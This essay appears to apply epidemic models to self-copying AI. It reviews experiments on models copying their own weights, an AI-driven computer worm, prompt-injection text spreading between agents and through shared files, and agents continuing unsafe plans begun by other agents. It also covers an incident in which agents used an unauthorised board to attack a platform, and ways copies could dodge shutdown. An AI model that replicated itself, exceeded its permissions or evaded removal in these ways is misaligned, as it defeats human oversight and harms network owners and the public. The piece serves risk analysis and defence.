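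More than half of the models tended to create too many copies. Over ten trials, Qwen-2.5-72B created 66 copies, while Claude Sonnet 4 created 20 for the same task. Both models succeeded in every trial, so measuring only success would not have revealed the difference. Forbidding agents to use extra resources helped with some models. It cut the share of trials in which o4-mini copied itself from 90% to 20%, but for Qwen3-32B the share fell only from 100% to 90%.

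These agents made copies only where they already had control, and they did not break into anything. They tended to overuse resources, which is very different from trying to escape. Air and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests by the end of 2025, even though models' measured ability had risen from 5% to 60% in two years.

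*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) adds removal to a test of this kind by having an automated process periodically shut down some of the running services to reclaim resources. The test can show how an agent responds to losing copies, but not how quickly real defenders would find and delete them.

### A worm that an AI agent controls

An agent's files can spread to machines that are far too small to run its model. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built such a worm and released it in an isolated network. On a machine with a suitable processor, the worm can start its own copy of a language model. On other machines, its copies send prompts to a model running elsewhere. This design avoids the shortage of suitable machines in Palisade's scenario, but disconnecting the few machines that run the model would disable every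 copy that depends on them.

The network had 33 virtual machines, five of them meant to represent machines with graphics processors. Guan and colleagues ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each.

| Stage | Average number of machines | Share of the 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Worm correctly identified a weakness | 31.3 | 95% |
| Worm took over the machine | 23.1 | 70% |
| Machine ran a copy of the worm | 20.4 | 62% |

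The paper gives the share of the network taken over as 73.8%, which matches 23.1 divided by the 31.3 weaknesses found rather than by the 33 machines.

The worm's spread had slowed but not stopped when the runs ended, so the 62% is not a final size and does not show that 38% of machines would escape such a worm. The worm took about five days to reach half of the network, or 16 to 17 machines. In the last two days it must have reached about four more if "half" refers to machines with copies, or between six and seven more if it refers to machines taken over.

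The network also had no antivirus software, active firewall or intrusion detection system, so none of the usual defences were removing copies. In an SIR epidemic, hosts escape because infected hosts stop transmitting. Here the worm had not yet managed to infect the remaining machines, so the shortfall was not due to burnout.

The SI model is a better comparison. If an SI infection starts on one of 33 machines and reaches half of them on day five, it reaches 80% of them, or about 26 machines, by day seven. The worm reached somewhat fewer. Its growth was roughly linear at first, rather than exponential, and then slowed as more of the remaining machines were hard to break into. Epidemics slow in the same way when the most susceptible hosts are infected first, but here the harder machines were not permanently protected. Break-ins succeeded in 44% of attempts, and after a failure another copy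 could try again with a different plan.

The worm set up a new copy of itself on 88% of the machines it had taken over. But every copy in these runs used a shared pool of processors outside the test network, so none had to install a model. Guan and colleagues tested model installation separately, and it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. They acknowledge that a worm starting with only one machine able to run its model might spread more slowly.

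Even with this help, the worm took days to spread, while Slammer took minutes. It needed hundreds of model responses for each target. In five days, people could patch machines and disconnect infected ones, as they did during Code Red, although faster models would give them less time.

Patching gives less protection against this worm than against an ordinary one, because the worm can look for another flaw when one is fixed. It could also use flaws disclosed after its model's training had ended. When given public information about such flaws, it succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts on three extra machines that had them. Guan and colleagues planted at least one weakness on every machine and let every machine reach every other, so their results don't show how common such weaknesses are in a well-defended network or how many real machines the worm could infect.

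### Instructions that pass from agent to agent

Instructions can also infect agents that people are already running, without installing a new program. In *AgentWorm* (originally called ClawWorm), Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this on OpenClaw, a personal AI agent program with more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. An infected agent keeps the malicious text in its settings and passes it to other agents it talks to.

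The text settled in a new agent, ran and spread onward in 63% of 2,250 trials with five models. The rate ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. Zhang, Wei and colleagues also restarted infected agents five times in each of 90 trials, and the text was still there every time. No agent removed the text on its own, so recovery in these tests would have required a person or some other outside process.

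The researchers also followed chains of infection through up to five agents. When agents passed on the text in an unchanged file or web page, the average chain reached between four and five agents. When they had to write the text out themselves, the wording became weaker and vaguer, and the average fell to three. William Farr's idea that a germ weakens as it spreads does seem to describe this infection.

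#### Where the 95% comes from

Zhang, Wei and colleagues estimated the effect on all 40,000 agents with an SIS model, in which a cleaned agent can catch the infection again. They assumed that each agent contacts five others per cycle, where a cycle is a round of contacts rather than a number of days, and that each infected agent has a 5% chance of recovery per cycle. Under these assumptions, the infected share settles at 95% to 97%, depending on the model. This is not a finding about OpenClaw, because the 5%, which stands for occasional cleaning by owners, was assumed and not measured.

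The table shows how much the assumptions matter. The first two rows are the paper's results, and the last two come from applying its formula to agents with one contact per cycle.

| Contacts per cycle | Chance of recovery per cycle | Infected share, Kimi-K2.5 | Infected share, Minimax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 95% | 97% |
| 5 | 50% | 37% | 58% |
| 1 | 5% | 85% | 92% |
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

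The paper's use of the symbol R0 can also mislead. Its values of 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5 and 4.2 for Minimax-M2.5 are new infections per cycle, but an infection that lasts many cycles produces far more. The 5% recovery rate implies an R0 of 21 to 32 over a whole infection. Using this larger R0, the equilibrium is 1 − 1/R0, or about 95% to 97%.

#### Immunity that nobody had switched on

OpenClaw already includes an option that blocked all infections in the tests. It confines an agent's actions to a temporary, isolated workspace (a sandbox), so changes to the agent's settings disappear when the session ends. But when Zhang, Wei and colleagues examined 82 configuration files that people had published online, none had the option turned on. Those files may not be typical of all installations, and only 14 of the files they collected came from active installations.

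Other defences worked less well. Restricting the commands an agent could run stopped the worm from doing its intended damage, but the text still settled in 75% of agents and 70% passed it on. The paper calls these agents asymptomatic carriers. Written warnings reduced the overall success rate from 65% to 37% at best. With five contacts and a 5% recovery rate, a 37% success rate still leaves about 95% of agents infected at equilibrium by the paper's formula. Such partial protection would therefore do little unless people also cleaned infected agents much faster.

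### Infection through shared files

Instructions can spread between agents that never talk to each other. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), each simulated person has a private assistant, and the assistants are connected only by the files their users share. An assistant reads an infected file, keeps the instructions in its memory, and later includes them in a file that somebody else's assistant reads.

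The largest simulations had 30 assistants and began with three infected files. The share of assistants infected depended on the model they used.

| Model | Assistants reached |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90–100% |

Assistants infected early in an outbreak infected an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others. This reproduction number fell below 1 later, as uninfected assistants ran out. The same happens after the peak of an SIR epidemic, but also in the SI model, where every host eventually catches the infection, so a reproduction number below 1 does not mean that the remaining hosts will escape. They escape only if infected hosts stop transmitting soon enough, and the users in these simulations did nothing except ask their assistants to read, write and edit files.

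The early reproduction numbers are not suitable for the final-size relation, which requires R0. R0 covers the whole infectious period, and here that period had no clear end. With three of 30 assistants infected at the start, early values of 1.3 to 2.1 would give final sizes of 57% to 85%, but two of the models exceeded that range.

Limited exposure to infected files slowed the spread more than assistants' resistance to infection did. Across the smaller simulations, 69% to 100% of assistants that read an infected file adopted its instructions, depending on the model, but only 18% to 55% of the files that clean assistants read were infected. In the larger simulations, growth was again roughly linear, with about one more assistant infected every two time steps. With GPT-5.6 Luna, a group of assistants at the edge of each network stayed uninfected.

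Transmission was also very uneven. About 53% of infected assistants infected no others, while the most infectious 20% caused 69% of transmissions. In one run, a single file kept infecting readers for 41 time steps and caused 22 of the run's 30 infections, either directly or through assistants it had infected.

Infected files make removal harder because they keep circulating after someone cleans the assistant that wrote them. *Share-Borne AI Virus* argues that clearing an assistant's memory would not end an outbreak, since the next infected file could infect it again. This is plausible, but the simulations did not test it. Removal could be easier than for other infections in one respect, because the main version of the attack relied on an attacker-controlled online service to keep the instructions intact. Blocking that service would interrupt the spread, much as WannaCry's kill switch did.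 Another version does not use the service, but its instructions degrade as they pass between assistants.

Screening could provide some immunity. A simple classifier detected every infected memory from the main attack, but it also flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones. Stronger models seem harder to infect. The researchers needed 4,002 test jobs to develop an attack that spread reliably among assistants using GPT-5.6 Luna, and they gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost. They do not take this as evidence that Grok 4.6 is immune, since Luna had looked similarly resistant at that stage.

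### Behaviour that spreads by example

An AI agent can adopt another agent's behaviour without receiving a prompt that includes instructions to copy the prompt. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised message board while attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, and about 700 joined the attack.

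Those figures resemble an attack rate of 58%, but they count every agent that took part and don't show how many got the idea from another agent. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) warn in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* that nobody knows how the agents came to be on the same board. Some may have found it independently or received the same information with their tasks.

Wu and colleagues at Tencent separated spread into exposure and adoption, and tested each on its own. To test exposure, they checked whether supposedly separate runs could exchange information in 14 public set-ups for testing AI agents. In one common set-up, three newly created messages passed from one run to another. Turning off the receiving run's network access blocked them. The test involved no AI model, so it shows that a path existed but not that an agent would find it.

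In the adoption experiment, agents received 20 tasks under three conditions. They got a normal task, a direct request to take a prohibited action, or the unfinished work of another agent that was about to take the same action. The table shows how often each model took the prohibited action.

| Model | Normal task | Direct request | Another agent's unfinished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
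| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

An agent that almost never starts a harmful plan may still be quite likely to continue one. Its refusal of direct requests is also a poor guide to whether it will continue a plan that another agent began. GLM-5.3-Flash refused or failed to carry out 90% of direct requests, but it completed the harmful action in 40% of cases when another agent seemed to have begun it. The low rates on normal tasks are uncertain because each model attempted each task only once. Even zero cases in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

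In Wu and colleagues' model, R0 is the number of other sessions an affected agent reaches before it recovers, multiplied by the chance that each adopts the behaviour. If that chance were between 40% and 95%, an affected agent would need to reach only about 1.1 to 2.5 others for R0 to exceed 1. However, the experiment measured only whether an agent carried out a harmful action, not whether it passed the plan on. The unsafe work also came from a model that the researchers had modified to be less likely to refuse, and real messages between agents may be less persuasive.

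Wu and colleagues do not estimate R0 because contact and recovery rates have not been measured. They also warn against counting every harmless outcome as recovery. In 60 trials where DeepSeek-V4-Flash received only part of the unsafe work, it did no harm but never completed the task safely. It ran out of time in 22 trials and left the other 38 unresolved. In their model, recovered agents have no lasting immunity, and a reset session can become susceptible again.

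### Measured, assumed and unknown quantities

Researchers have measured success per attempt much more thoroughly than removal. The table lists the quantities that an estimate of final size would need.

| Quantity | Weights | Files or instructions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt or exposure | Measured: 0–33% for Qwen models copying themselves to easy targets | Measured: 44% of the AI worm's break-ins, 40–84% between OpenClaw agents, 69–100% through infected files | Measured: 40–95% after receiving another agent's unsafe work |
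| Attempts or contacts over time | Unknown outside tests | Assumed: five contacts per cycle in the OpenClaw projection | Unknown outside tests |
| Removal rate | Unknown | Assumed: 5% or 50% per cycle in the OpenClaw projection | Unknown outside tests |
| Immunity | Unknown: how well real defences would work | Measured: a sandbox blocked every OpenClaw infection, but none of 82 published configurations used one | Unknown: whether correcting an agent protects it later |
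| Pool of targets | Unknown: number of vulnerable machines that can run the model | Partly known: over 40,000 OpenClaw agents, but not how many are exposed | Unknown: number of sessions that can influence each other |
| Reproduction number | Unknown | Simulated: 1.3–2.1 early in outbreaks through shared files. Projected from assumed rates: 21–32 for OpenClaw | Unknown outside tests |
| Final size with realistic removal | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

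## Does the burnout argument apply to self-copying AI?

Nobody has measured the final size of an AI outbreak under realistic removal, so any prediction has to reason from other kinds of epidemic. An optimistic prediction, the burnout argument, goes like this:

1. Epidemics leave some hosts uninfected because infected hosts stop transmitting before the infection has reached everyone.
2. Self-copying AI would spread by the same kind of process.
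3. People would remove its copies for good, and fast enough to keep R0 low.
4. Many of the machines it could infect would therefore escape.

No author seems to have made the burnout argument in terms of R0 and final size, so this section reconstructs it. The closest version is by the philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a version of which also appeared in Quillette as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). He thinks it plausible that AI systems will one day reproduce outside human control, either by accident or because somebody releases them. But he expects defenders to catch up long before the infection reaches every computer, as they have with computer viruses, and he adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

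Boudry was answering two biologists and an AI researcher who had warned in April 2026 about AI systems that evolve by natural selection. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) reject his reassurance. They argue that when experts disagree and the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, regulators should plan for the worst. They also cite the Palisade experiments as a sign that the threat is near. The models in those experiments were instructed to copy themselves, so the results are evidence that they can do so, not that they would without being told to.

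Boudry's point about parasites concerns death, not infection. Measles in southern Greenland and Epstein-Barr virus reached nearly everyone, but neither came close to wiping out its hosts. The parasites alive today are also a biased sample, because a parasite that exterminated its only host would have disappeared too. In a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry adds that viruses often become less lethal over time. That doesn't imply fewer infections either, since a host that survives longer may infect more others.

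The first premise is true of SIR epidemics, but it does not specify how many hosts escape. Slammer and Witty had such a large R0 that almost no machine they could reach escaped by luck. The argument therefore depends on whether AI would spread in a similar way and how quickly people would remove it.

### Rented machines and shared lists

The final-size relation assumes a fixed pool of hosts. Self-copying AI might not depend on one, because it could rent machines instead of breaking into them. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an online essay from early 2026, describes how this could work for agents like OpenClaw. About 50 kilobytes of text define such an agent, and the language model it uses can run elsewhere. To copy itself, the agent only has to upload the text to a server and start the agent program there.

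In the essay's harmless example, a user asks her agent to make a copy of itself. While she sleeps, it uses her hosting account to create a server, installs the program and starts a second agent. Some hosting companies offer small servers for free. Otherwise the agent needs money, which it might get from paid work, donations, scams or a payment card from its user.

Agents that spread by renting servers would be limited by money and by hosting companies' willingness to serve them, rather than by a fixed supply of vulnerable machines, because the companies can add servers as long as customers pay for them. The final-size relation predicts what fraction of a fixed population escapes infection, so it would not apply to these agents.

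Even with a fixed pool of susceptible machines, copies might spread more efficiently than a germ by choosing their targets. Copies that shared a list of the machines they had taken over would waste few attempts on those machines. If they wasted none, any outbreak that took off would reach every susceptible machine, even if people later removed every copy. But the copies would have to communicate to share a list, and defenders might detect or block that communication.

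Copies may also be too similar for the SIR model, in which each host recovers independently. Wu and colleagues note that shared prompts and common model versions can cause failures to cluster. A trick that gets past one agent may get past thousands like it. A method for detecting one copy may also expose every other copy that runs the same model in the same way. This would favour the burnout argument, because removal could speed up suddenly once somebody had studied a single copy.

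### How long a copy would have to survive

Suppose self-copying AI spreads through a fixed pool of machines and picks its targets at random. Each copy makes one new copy a day while all the targets are still open, meaning vulnerable and not yet running the AI.

Under these assumptions, R0 equals the average number of days that a copy survives. The inverse final-size formula gives the R0 needed to reach 90% of targets:

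R0 = −ln(0.1)/0.9 = 2.56

The AI would therefore reach 90% of the targets if its copies survived for an average of 2.6 days. It would reach half if they survived for an average of 1.4 days, and 99% if they survived for an average of 4.7 days. If copies survived for less than a day on average, there would be no large outbreak.

Air and colleagues cite a median detection time of 10 days. If people found and removed copies at a constant rate, that median would mean a copy survived about 14 days on average. If each copy made one new copy a day, R0 would be about 14, and fewer than one target in a million would escape.

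But one copy a day is an arbitrary rate. The Palisade models needed only 30 to 60 minutes per copy, though they did not have to find their own targets. The table shows how the result depends on the copying rate.

| New copies made by each copy while all targets are open | Average survival needed for any large outbreak | Average survival needed to reach 90% | Result if copies survive for 14 days |
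|---|---|---|---|
| One an hour | More than 1 hour | 2.6 hours | Practically every target infected |
| One a day | More than 1 day | 2.6 days | Practically every target infected |
| One a week | More than 7 days | 18 days | 80% infected |
| One a month | More than 30 days | 77 days | Outbreak dies out |

The same removal speed can therefore lead to saturation, a fifth of targets escaping, or no epidemic. Nobody knows which row is closest to reality.

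Saturation is harder if some machines are more susceptible than others. If susceptibility followed a gamma distribution with a variance of 1, infecting 90% of machines would require an R0 of 10. If each copy made one new copy a day, it would have to survive for 10 days, rather than the 2.6 days needed if all machines were equally susceptible. This assumes that hard-to-infect machines stay hard to infect, which may not be true if copies can keep trying different methods.

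### Whether people would notice

Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes experts who doubt that the Palisade results represent an immediate danger. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, describes the tests as fairly standard break-in tasks that an AI carried out against deliberately vulnerable machines. He says copying a full language model is nothing like copying a small worm.

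The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, roughly 300 million times the size of the Slammer worm. Sending it takes about 16 minutes at one gigabit per second and more than a day at 10 megabits per second. A company that monitors its network has a good chance of noticing a transfer that large.

The new copy then needs expensive processors, which their owner probably bought or rented for some other purpose. Conficker survived for years partly because it did little that the owners of infected computers would notice. An AI that occupied costly hardware might survive for a much shorter time. Watkins thinks the hardware requirements currently rule out self-replication altogether for the most capable models, such as Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability.

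Existing defences would add to these obstacles. In Fortune's *A new AI-powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares* (2026), one expert said that companies' monitoring, authentication barriers and operational friction could dramatically change the results of the AI worm experiment. The experiment's test network had almost none of these protections. Real companies might block more break-ins and find successful ones sooner, both of which would reduce R0.

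Air and colleagues give several reasons why detection could still be difficult. Their models transferred the weights by several methods and set up each new copy differently, so defenders could not rely on a fixed pattern. Large file transfers and busy graphics processors are also normal at companies that work with AI, so copies could be hardest to detect at the companies most likely to own machines that can run them.

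The experiments also don't show how well a copy could hide if it tried. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no tools or instructions for covering its tracks. An attacker would have no reason to leave these out.

The objection about size is much weaker for agents that copy only their text files. *Personality Self-Replicators* estimates that uploading those files would take about a second. An agent that did nothing obviously illegal would look like any other web application that uses a language model. Its main weakness would be depending on companies that could refuse to serve it.

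### Cutting off a copy's support

*Personality Self-Replicators* lists four main ways to shut such agents down. Hosting companies can switch off the agents' servers, companies that run language models can block their requests, payment companies can cut off their money, and security researchers can look for flaws in the agent programs. According to the essay, shutdown should be simple for an agent that uses an ordinary host and a commercial model.

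A model provider's ability to disable agents is a strong point in favour of the burnout argument. Unlike a doctor treating patients with a virus, the provider could stop every agent that depended on its models at once, without finding the infected machines one by one or relying on their owners to be careful.

The essay also explains how agents might get around each measure. They could disguise their requests or switch to another model, including one whose weights anyone can download. They could move to hosts that are harder to trace. Blocking a cryptocurrency might not help for long if agents could switch to new currencies faster than anyone could shut down the old ones. The essay concludes that shutdown could be anywhere from simple to very difficult.

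A block would also have to last. Suppose that copies survive for 2.6 days and each makes one new copy a day, and that a provider disables 99% of them early in the outbreak. If nothing else changed, the remaining 1% would grow back to the original number in about seven and a half days if nearly all targets were still open, and in about a week and a half at most. Disabling the copies would only delay the epidemic, as a lockdown does when it comes too early. A permanent measure that prevented 61% of new copies would work better, because it would reduce R0 from 2.56 to 1.

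Providers have no such control over an AI that runs its own model. Guan and colleagues designed their worm to run a freely available model on stolen processors, so refusals and usage limits at commercial AI companies would not stop it. They also point out that once several machines were running the model, removing any one of them would not stop the spread. Defenders would have to find all of those machines.

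### Removal that does not last

Removal reduces the final size only if it is permanent, and cleaning a machine without fixing the flaw is not enough.

With an R0 of 2.56, an infection that leaves lasting immunity reaches 90% of targets and dies out. If cleaned machines are immediately susceptible again, as agents are in the OpenClaw projection by Zhang and colleagues, 61% of targets are infected at any one time, and the infection eventually reaches every target.

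Ordinary malware has returned even after police action. *Personality Self-Replicators* gives the example of Emotet. In 2021, law enforcement agencies from eight countries seized its servers and made arrests, but within a year it was spreading again.

*You can't just unplug superintelligence* argues that AI would be as hard to remove as computer viruses, because a model is a set of files that people can store in countless places. In some successful runs of the Palisade tests, the agent downloaded the Qwen weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the machine it was running on. Deleting every active copy would have left the published weights available for another attempt.

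However, a stored copy does not transmit by itself, and restarting it does not necessarily cause another epidemic. After an outbreak has reached 90% of targets, only 10% are still open. If the others have lasting protection, a restarted copy makes an average of 2.56 × 0.1, or about 0.26, new copies, so the new outbreak would quickly die out.

Stored copies matter more at the beginning, when nearly every target can still be infected. In the SIR model with an R0 of 2.56, a single copy has a 39% chance of dying out early. If somebody started a new copy each time the last outbreak failed, the chance of five failures in a row would be less than 1%. Early extinction would be more likely if a few copies did most of the spreading, as *Share-Borne AI Virus* found among AI assistants, but repeated attempts could overcome that too.

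Stored copies could also start another epidemic after someone found a new flaw in machines that had been patched. If the new flaw made every target vulnerable again, a second outbreak with the same R0 would reach 90% of them. If luck alone decided which ones escaped each time, 1% would escape both outbreaks and 0.1% would escape three. Real machines would not all have the same chance, since those with careful owners would be more likely to escape every time.

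#### Defences that select for harder targets

Müller and colleagues raise another objection to lasting removal. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary of their April paper, compares self-copying AI to bacteria that evolve resistance to antibiotics. Unless control is perfect, the copies that avoid it are the ones that reproduce. AI could also change faster than bacteria, because it could pass on what it had learned and redesign itself rather than wait for useful mutations.

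A defence that works at first could fail if a copy changes in a way that lets it avoid the defence. Suppose defenders have reduced R0 to 0.8, so that each release leads to an average of four further copies before the outbreak dies out. If one in 1,000 new copies (an invented rate) has such a change, 1,000 releases would produce about four resistant copies, any of which could start a larger outbreak. A defence that keeps outbreaks very small leaves fewer chances for a resistant copy to appear.

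Boudry accepts that efforts to eradicate such systems would favour the copies that are hardest to destroy. He expects an arms race that neither side wins permanently, with people using well-behaved AI systems to hunt the others. This is plausible if the two sides stay roughly equal. But the infection would then remain, and machines that escaped one wave would be exposed to the next, so this would not be burnout.

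### Machines that were never susceptible

Most machines might escape self-copying AI even if none of its copies were ever removed. Few internet servers have processors that can run the models Air and colleagues tested. Other machines sit behind a firewall or have no flaw that the AI can exploit. For similar reasons, the Slammer worm infected less than 0.1% of the machines online.

People can also patch more machines during an outbreak, as they did with Code Red, and they could use AI to help. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and fix weaknesses, and dividing networks into isolated parts to slow a worm's spread.

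Lie, an expert outside the project, told Scientific American that the worm can learn and does not depend on a single weakness, so these protections are less secure against it. Guan and colleagues warn that the worm could use a newly published flaw within days, before many organisations had installed the patch.

Finding more targets can raise R0 as well as the number of susceptible machines. Suppose that 10,000 machines are susceptible to an AI that searches for targets at random and has an R0 of 1.5. It would infect 58% of them, or about 5,800. If learning to exploit another flaw doubled the pool to 20,000, the AI's searches would succeed twice as often and R0 would rise to 3. It would then infect 94% of the larger pool, or about 18,800 machines, more than three times as many as before.

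The hardware limit is also weakening. The larger Qwen model needs two high-end processors, which cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent. Qwen3.6-27B, which did better in the tests, needs one that costs $1 to $2 an hour. Air and colleagues say that models of this size are within reach of the best consumer graphics cards. Many machines that are now safe because of their hardware may therefore lose that protection.

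The conclusion that many machines would escape infection is more convincing than the burnout argument for it. They would escape mainly because the AI could not infect them, and that protection would last only as long as it found no way in.

### Whether uninfected machines would protect people

Someone who escapes measles does not get ill from it, but self-copying AI may harm people whose own computers escape infection, because its hosts are machines. When WannaCry disrupted hospitals in England, it affected patients whether or not their own computers were infected.

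Some of the most likely harms need very few infected machines. *Personality Self-Replicators* predicts that agents will run cryptocurrency scams, send phishing messages that trick people into giving up passwords, and produce large amounts of spam. One agent could contact thousands of people without infecting their machines. The essay still compares the overall threat to that of computer viruses, which waste money and time and damage trust but do not endanger civilisation. It argues that a model spreading its own weights would be more dangerous, because it might also be capable enough to take power from people.

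The damage a worm does depends only loosely on how many machines it infects. Conficker infected millions and did little visible harm, while Witty infected only about 12,000 but destroyed data on many of them. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate that two worms from 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage respectively, even though NotPetya's designers had tried to limit its effects to Ukraine. They think that worst-case versions of the two attacks, with modest changes to the code, could have caused about $100 billion.

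Halstead and Righetti also asked cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters to imagine that AI allowed a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop the most powerful kinds of exploit, which work against widely used software and spread without any action by the user. Under that assumption, their median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their estimates of total damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Each round had only 17 to 21 respondents, and the question was about worms that people write with AI's help, not AI that copies itself. The figures are useful mainly as a sign that a worm can do enormous damage without reaching most computers.

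Reducing the number of infected machines would still help in many cases, because fewer copies could send fewer messages, attack fewer hospitals and use less computing power. The number matters most for the danger that Müller and colleagues emphasise, that copies would compete with people for shared resources. A thousand copies would use a negligible share of the world's electricity and processors, but hundreds of millions might not. People could then lose access to something they needed even if their own machines weren't infected.

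Boudry's comparison with parasites fails here for another reason. A parasite can't survive if it kills all its hosts, which limits how much it can harm them. Self-copying AI would need working machines, so the same limit would apply to how much it could damage machines. That limit would protect people only to the extent that the machines still needed them, for example to supply electricity and make repairs.
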